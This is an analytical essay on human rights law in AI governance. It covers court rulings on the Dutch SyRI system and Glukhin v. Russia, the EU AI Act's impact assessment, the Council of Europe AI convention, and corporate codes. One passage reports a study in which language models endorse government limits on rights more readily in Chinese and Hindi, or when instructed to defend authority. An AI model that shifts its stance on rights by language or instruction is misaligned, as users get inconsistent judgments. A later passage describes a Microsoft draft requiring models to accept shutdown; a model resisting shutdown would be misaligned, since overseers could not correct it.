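Canca's point about universality is better. She observes that once people turn from the UDHR to binding law, they rely on national interpretations that are no longer universal. A European ruling on health data, for example, doesn't bind a hospital in Texas. This weakens Latonero's description of human rights as a "robust and global" statement of basic values, because the UDHR is vague and much of the precision comes from national and regional courts.

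### Su's three criticisms of human rights law

Su, a legal scholar at the University of Toronto, thinks human rights law has advantages over ethics codes. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan counted at least 21 definitions of fairness, while courts and campaigners have spent decades narrowing the meaning of terms such as non-discrimination. Human rights law also gives countries a shared standard, which could make it harder for companies to move their work to countries with the weakest rules. But Su identifies three weaknesses that its supporters tend to underrate.

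The most familiar weakness of human rights law is poor international enforcement, although regional systems such as Europe's do better. Su's example is SenseNets, a Chinese company whose facial recognition products are used in the surveillance of Uyghurs in Xinjiang. The victims of this surveillance have no clear legal remedy. People can sue in countries with strong legal systems, so human rights law tends to offer least where abuses are worst. Ethics codes offer those victims even less, so weak enforcement is hardly a reason to prefer them.

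Su also doubts that human rights law can change the structures that produce abuses, because most cases concern individuals. Somebody who wins a privacy case against the police may restrict one use of facial recognition, but the trade in personal data that made the technology so common will continue. She cites research finding that enforcing social rights in poorer countries has tended to benefit the middle and upper classes rather than the poor.

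In reply, she cites a finding by Canadian regulators that the facial recognition company Clearview AI had carried out mass surveillance of Canadians. The regulators did look beyond any one person's complaint, but they applied Canadian privacy statutes, so their finding is better evidence for data protection law than for international human rights law.

Su's third criticism is that companies can co-opt human rights by absorbing them into ordinary management as a set of indicators to satisfy. Her example is the Bisha mine in Eritrea, which the Canadian company Nevsun operated. In 2015, an outside assessor concluded that the risk of child labour there was "remote". Five years later, Canada's Supreme Court allowed Eritrean workers who alleged torture to sue Nevsun in Canada. The assessment and the ruling concerned different abuses, so they don't contradict each other, but a reassuring finding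 about one right was clearly no guide to the others.

Her second example, BSR's assessment of Facebook in Myanmar, fits less well because the assessment's main problem was what BSR left out, rather than an obsession with measurement. Su also repeats Latonero and Agarwal's mistake about how BSR graded Facebook's involvement.

More troublingly, she argues that a company could defend itself against the people it has harmed by using a finished assessment to show that it followed the procedure. Human rights law would then be, she writes, "arguably as weak" as self-adopted ethics codes. Companies would be using legal language for ethics washing. A regulator like the one Yeung and colleagues propose could help, but only if it examined how systems affected people as well as the paperwork. Su adds that the debate over how to assess AI systems skips the earlier question of whether companies should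 build some of them at all.

### Human rights as a standard for language models

Researchers have also begun to use human rights to examine AI models' answers. In *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?*, Samway, Takagi and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4.1 to write 144 scenarios in which a government restricts one of 24 UDHR rights, mildly or severely, in normal times or during an emergency. They translated the scenarios into seven other languages and scored eleven models' responses from 1 (strongly reject the restriction) to 5 (strongly endorse it). The models accepted limits on economic, social and cultural rights more readily than limits on civil and political rights, and most were more accepting in Chinese and Hindi than in English. GPT-3.5 averaged 2.82 in Spanish and 4.6 in Hindi. Instructions also had a large effect. Gemma 3 27B averaged 2.27 by default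 but nearly 5 when told to defend government authority, while Claude Sonnet 4 stayed at 2.4 under the same instruction. The researchers queried the models between June and October 2025, so current models may behave differently. A high score is not necessarily a mistake, because human rights law permits some restrictions and the researchers did not check which restrictions in their scenarios would pass a proportionality test. The gap between languages is harder to defend, since translating a scenario does not make the restriction more justified.

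## Binding law and voluntary commitments since 2018

In 2018, van Veen and Cath argued that human rights institutions could keep up with AI, but they cited no court ruling on AI. European courts have since issued at least two relevant rulings. Both apply Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life, and in both cases the defendant was a state.

### Two rulings against governments

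The first case concerned SyRI (Systeem Risico Indicatie), which the Dutch government used to look for benefit and tax fraud. Municipalities, the tax authority and other public bodies pooled their files, and a processor replaced names with codes. A risk model then assigned points for suspicious signs, with more points for rarer ones. One sign might be that two benefit claimants had registered at different addresses but seemed to live together. If somebody's score passed a threshold, analysts at the labour inspectorate looked at the decoded data and decided whether to issue a "risk report", which marked that person as worth investigating. The report could stay on a register for two years without the person knowing.

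A coalition of civil society groups sued, and a trade union joined them. The Hague District Court (2020) accepted much of the government's case. It agreed that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim and that welfare fraud, which the state put at between half a billion and one billion euros, was large enough to justify some intrusion. It also rejected the argument that SyRI had achieved too little to be necessary.

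The government lost on the last step of the proportionality test, the fair balance. It kept the risk model, the indicators and the data for each project secret, so neither the judges nor the people under suspicion could check them, and the judges could not confirm the government's claim that it had validated the model. The government had also used SyRI only in "problem districts". The judges saw a risk that the model would pick out people for being poor or having an immigrant background, and without seeing the model they could not tell whether the safeguards dealt with that risk. Nobody independent reviewed a project before it began.

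The court ruled that the SyRI provisions had no binding effect on the claimants or the people they represented. But it refused to order the government to publish its risk models or destroy the data, so the claimants stopped the system without finding out how it had scored anyone.

The judges found no sign that SyRI used deep learning, although the legislation allowed it. The ruling is about secret scoring, and its reasoning would apply at least as well to a more complicated model.

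The second case did involve AI. In August 2019 Nikolay Glukhin rode the Moscow underground with a life-size cardboard figure of Konstantin Kotov, an activist facing prison over peaceful protests. Police found pictures of the protest on the messaging app Telegram, identified Glukhin within two days, and arrested him in the underground a week after the protest. A Moscow court fined him 20,000 roubles, about €283. Russian law requires advance notice of a one-person protest that uses a "quickly (de)assembled object", and the court decided that the cardboard figure was one.

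In *Case of Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), the European Court of Human Rights accepted Glukhin's claim that the police had used facial recognition twice, first to identify him from pictures and then to find him through the underground's cameras. He couldn't prove it, because Russian law did not require the police to record their use of the technology. The judges accepted his account partly because the government offered no other explanation for how the police had identified him so fast. The ruling matters for later cases because people rarely have direct evidence that an algorithm picked them out.

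The judges had "strong doubts" about the quality of the Russian law, which set no limits on the offences or people for which the police could use facial recognition. They assumed that the police had the legitimate aim of preventing crime, and decided the case on whether the use of facial recognition was necessary. They held that live facial recognition needs the highest level of justification, and that Glukhin had committed a minor offence that endangered nobody. They found unanimously that Russia had violated his right to private life and his freedom of expression, and awarded him €9,800 in damages and €6,400 in costs.

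In *Glukhin v. Russia*, the judges expressly declined to decide whether police facial recognition is acceptable in general. Cocito (2024) also reads the judgment as meaning that police may be able to use the technology on protesters, but only under detailed rules and with adequate safeguards against arbitrary use.

The two rulings had very different effects. The Dutch government did not appeal. Russia has probably paid Glukhin nothing, since it had stopped corresponding with the European court in March 2022 and ceased to be bound by the convention that September. Moscow had more than 220,000 cameras with live facial recognition by 2022, and there is no reason to think the judgment led the city to switch any of them off. This is the pattern Su described, in which human rights law helps least where abuses are worst.

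Judges decided the Dutch case on the secrecy of the government's model and the Russian case on the triviality of the offence, so neither court had to do the hardest kind of balancing. A government that published its model, or used facial recognition to find a murderer, would present a much harder case, and these rulings would give judges less guidance.

### The EU's impact assessment

Governments need to legislate to bind companies. Article 27 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, makes something like Latonero's main recommendation a legal duty. It requires an organisation to carry out a "fundamental rights impact assessment" before it first uses certain high-risk AI systems.

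The duty falls on the organisations that use a system, which the Act calls deployers, and not on the company that built it. It covers public bodies and private companies that provide public services, such as a private hospital, when they use most of the systems on the Act's list of high-risk uses. It also covers any company that uses AI to judge people's creditworthiness or to set the price of life or health insurance. The assessment has to describe:

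- how the organisation will use the system, for how long and how often
- which groups of people the system is likely to affect, and what harm it might do them
- how humans will oversee the system
- what the organisation will do if the harm occurs, including how people can complain

The organisation then sends the results to a regulator. This is an advance on 2018, when a bank could skip the assessment. But Article 27 does not require the bank to consult anyone who might be affected, or to publish the full assessment. BSR did both for its Myanmar assessment, which still left out the News Feed's ranking.

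Article 27 also repeats a weakness that the Dutch judges had criticised. The government had carried out one data protection assessment for the SyRI legislation as a whole, and the judges did not accept its reasons for not assessing each of the five later projects. Article 27 likewise lets an organisation rely on an earlier assessment in "similar cases", although the organisation must update anything that has changed. How far this weakens the requirement will depend largely on how strictly regulators interpret "similar".

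Article 27 was due to apply from August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amendment that took effect in July, postponed it along with the Act's other high-risk duties. It will now apply to the listed uses, including lending and public benefits, from 2 December 2027. European data protection law already requires an assessment when an organisation processes personal data in a way likely to put people's rights at high risk.

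### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe, the 46-country body behind the European Convention on Human Rights, is separate from the EU. In September 2024 it opened a treaty on AI for signature. CADE's *European Union ratifies Council of Europe AI convention* calls this the first binding international treaty devoted to AI governance and human rights.

The Council of Europe's (2024) framework convention sets out broad duties. States must protect equality and privacy when they or others use AI, and ensure that somebody is accountable for harm. They must have measures to assess risks to human rights throughout a system's life, and must consider whether some uses need a ban or moratorium. The provisions on remedies are the most concrete. People affected by a decision should get enough information to contest it and have an authority to complain to. If these provisions had bound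 the Netherlands when it ran SyRI, its secret risk reports would have been difficult to reconcile with them.

The convention sets looser requirements for companies than for governments. A state must apply it in full to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For all other companies, the state only has to "address risks and impacts", either by applying the convention's principles or by taking "other appropriate measures". Norway chose the principles and Ukraine chose other measures. When the EU ratified the convention on 15 May 2026, it declared that it would apply the principles to companies through the AI Act. An amendment postponing the Act's high-risk duties took effect about ten weeks later.

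The convention also has wide exemptions. It does not cover national defence, states need not apply it to activities that protect their national security, and it mostly excludes research on systems not yet available for use. Access Now's *Why human rights must be at the core of AI governance* argues that the exemptions in this convention and the AI Act "make a mockery" of any claim to rights-based governance. It points out that Israel signed the convention while using AI to select targets in Gaza, a use that the defence exemption excludes.

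The AI Act imposes duties and fines on companies, so "mockery" is too strong a word for it. The word is more accurate for the convention, though the more immediate problem is that the convention is not in force. To take effect, it needs five ratifications, at least three by Council of Europe member states. In October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* listed 20 states and the EU as signatories, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan. Only the EU had ratified it. Once in force, the convention will rely on periodic reports to a conference of the member governments, and it creates no court of its own.

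The UN has meanwhile continued to produce soft law. In June 2025 its Working Group on Business and Human Rights, a panel of independent experts, published a non-binding report on how governments and companies buy and use AI. The subject was useful because most organisations get their AI from somebody else and may assume that the supplier has dealt with the risks. Under the UN Guiding Principles, which are also non-binding, buyers have their own responsibility to check. The experts saw governments moving from voluntary guidance towards binding law, but found the rules fragmented and full of exceptions.

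### What became of the company codes

Google revised its AI principles on 4 February 2025. It removed the list of technologies that it would not pursue, including its promises on weapons and surveillance and its exclusion of technologies whose purpose contravenes human rights. The revised principles still mention "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights", but no longer use them to exclude technologies. Google now says that it will use human oversight, due diligence and feedback to align its work with those principles, and with "user goals" and "social responsibility".

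The new wording is broader in one respect, because due diligence could in principle apply to everything Google makes, while the old exclusion depended on a technology's purpose. But the old list ruled some things out, so if Google had built a targeting system for a weapon in 2019, its critics could have quoted the rule it had broken. It is much harder to show that a company has failed to align its work with a principle.

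Google needed nobody's permission to make the change, which is probably the best evidence for what Yeung and colleagues wrote about self-regulation. The EU has also weakened its commitments, but it had to pass an amendment in public, and the duties it postponed still have a date when they take effect.

In September 2026 Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its own models, which THE Journal described that month in *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training. The draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. It requires models to accept shutdown and to fail at a task rather than work around the rules. These requirements are more precise than the six principles of 2018, and outsiders could test some of them, for instance by trying to shut a model down halfway through a job. However,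 they address a different problem from Latonero's, because a model can obey its operator perfectly while the operator uses it to reject loan applicants unfairly.

The following month, Microsoft signed a cooperation agreement with the Council of Europe in Strasbourg (Daws, 2026). The Council of Europe (2026) describes it as a framework for promoting human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Microsoft's 2018 book never used the phrase "human rights", so the company's language has changed. But the agreement does not let anyone take Microsoft to the European Court of Human Rights, which hears cases only against states.

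### Latonero in government

Latonero himself went to work on a voluntary instrument. He joined the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the US Department of Commerce, as a senior policy adviser and worked on its AI Risk Management Framework, which came out in 2023. The framework is a guide for organisations that want to manage the risks of AI, and none of them has to use it. It sorts the work into four functions:

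- **Govern:** set up policies and assign responsibility.
- **Map:** understand the context and identify the risks.
- **Measure:** assess the risks and monitor them.
- **Manage:** decide which risks come first, and act on them.

Latonero then became deputy director of the White House's National AI Initiative Office, where he helped lead work on international AI policy, including President Biden's executive order on AI. In April 2024 he moved to the new US AI Safety Institute as head of international engagement, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*. His job was to help countries agree on guidance, testing and standards. The Trump administration renamed the institute in 2025, dropping the word "safety".

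In July 2024, the U.S. Department of State's *Risk Management Profile for Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* connected NIST's framework to human rights by showing where human rights work fits into each of the framework's four functions. Under "govern", for example, a company would publish a human rights policy, set up due diligence, and give people access to a remedy if its system harmed them. The profile's case for human rights is close to Latonero's in 2018. It calls them an "internationally recognized, universally applicable normative basis" for judging technology, and says that technologists still need help translating them.

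This was a sensible way to reach engineers, who are more likely to use a risk register than to consult the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. But the profile was non-binding guidance attached to a voluntary framework. It also described guidance on human rights due diligence for AI as still "under-developed", six years after Latonero asked companies and researchers to work on it.

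The profile did not last long as active policy. Trump took office six months later and rescinded Biden's executive order within days. The profile had no legal force, so nobody had to repeal it, and companies can still follow it. The State Department now keeps it in its archive of Biden-era web pages.

### Risse's three conditions

In *A Commentary on Why Global AI Governance is Failing Human Rights*, the Harvard philosopher Mathias Risse is pessimistic about these developments. He argues that regulation serves human rights only if a government meets three conditions at once. It must be able to enforce rules on the main developers and users of AI. It needs technological power, meaning that much advanced AI development happens within its jurisdiction. And it needs a commitment to rights that holds even when it conflicts with the interests of the state or the market.

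Risse argues that each of the three main regimes meets at most two of these conditions. China has reach and technology, but its laws protect people's data from companies and not from the state, and it uses AI to monitor and detain Uyghurs. The United States has the technology but little federal regulation and no comprehensive federal privacy law. The EU has the strongest commitment to rights but builds few of the leading models. Risse calls this a trilemma, although he accepts that a government could in principle meet all three.

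Glukhin's case supports his point about reach. The European Court of Human Rights was committed to rights and reasoned carefully, but it could do nothing about the cameras in Moscow.

The SyRI case is harder to reconcile with Risse's argument, because the Hague District Court had no technological power in his sense but could stop the system through its authority over the government running it. Much of the harm that worries human rights lawyers comes from organisations such as police forces, benefits offices and banks using AI on people who live in the same country. A court can deal with these organisations wherever the software comes from. Similarly, Article 27 will require a bank in Milan to assess its lending model even if a Californian company built it. Technological power matters much more for decisions that developers make during training, and Risse is probably right that Europe has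 limited influence there. His second condition is therefore necessary for only some kinds of regulation.

He may also be too generous to the EU on the third condition. A commitment that withstands market pressure should not be delayed by 16 months when companies find the rules burdensome. The European Commission defends the delay by saying that the technical standards companies need to comply were not ready. That is a fair reason to delay some of the engineering requirements but a weaker one for delaying Article 27, since a benefits office does not need a technical standard to write down whom its system might harm and how they can complain.

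The United States does somewhat better than the word "trilemma" suggests. Risse himself lists federal laws on credit reporting, health data and children's data, and civil rights statutes that agencies have applied to hiring and lending algorithms. He reasonably objects that these laws mainly protect consumers and fair markets rather than human dignity. But an applicant wrongly refused a loan can use some of them against the bank, which she cannot do with either of the UN covenants.

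Risse is not quite right to conclude that all three jurisdictions have ratified the human rights framework and lack only the will to use it. China has signed but never ratified the covenant on civil and political rights, the United States has done the same with the covenant on economic and social rights, and the EU is a party to neither, although all its member states are parties to both. China's omission is the serious one, because the covenant on civil and political rights protects the rights that Chinese surveillance in Xinjiang most directly threatens.
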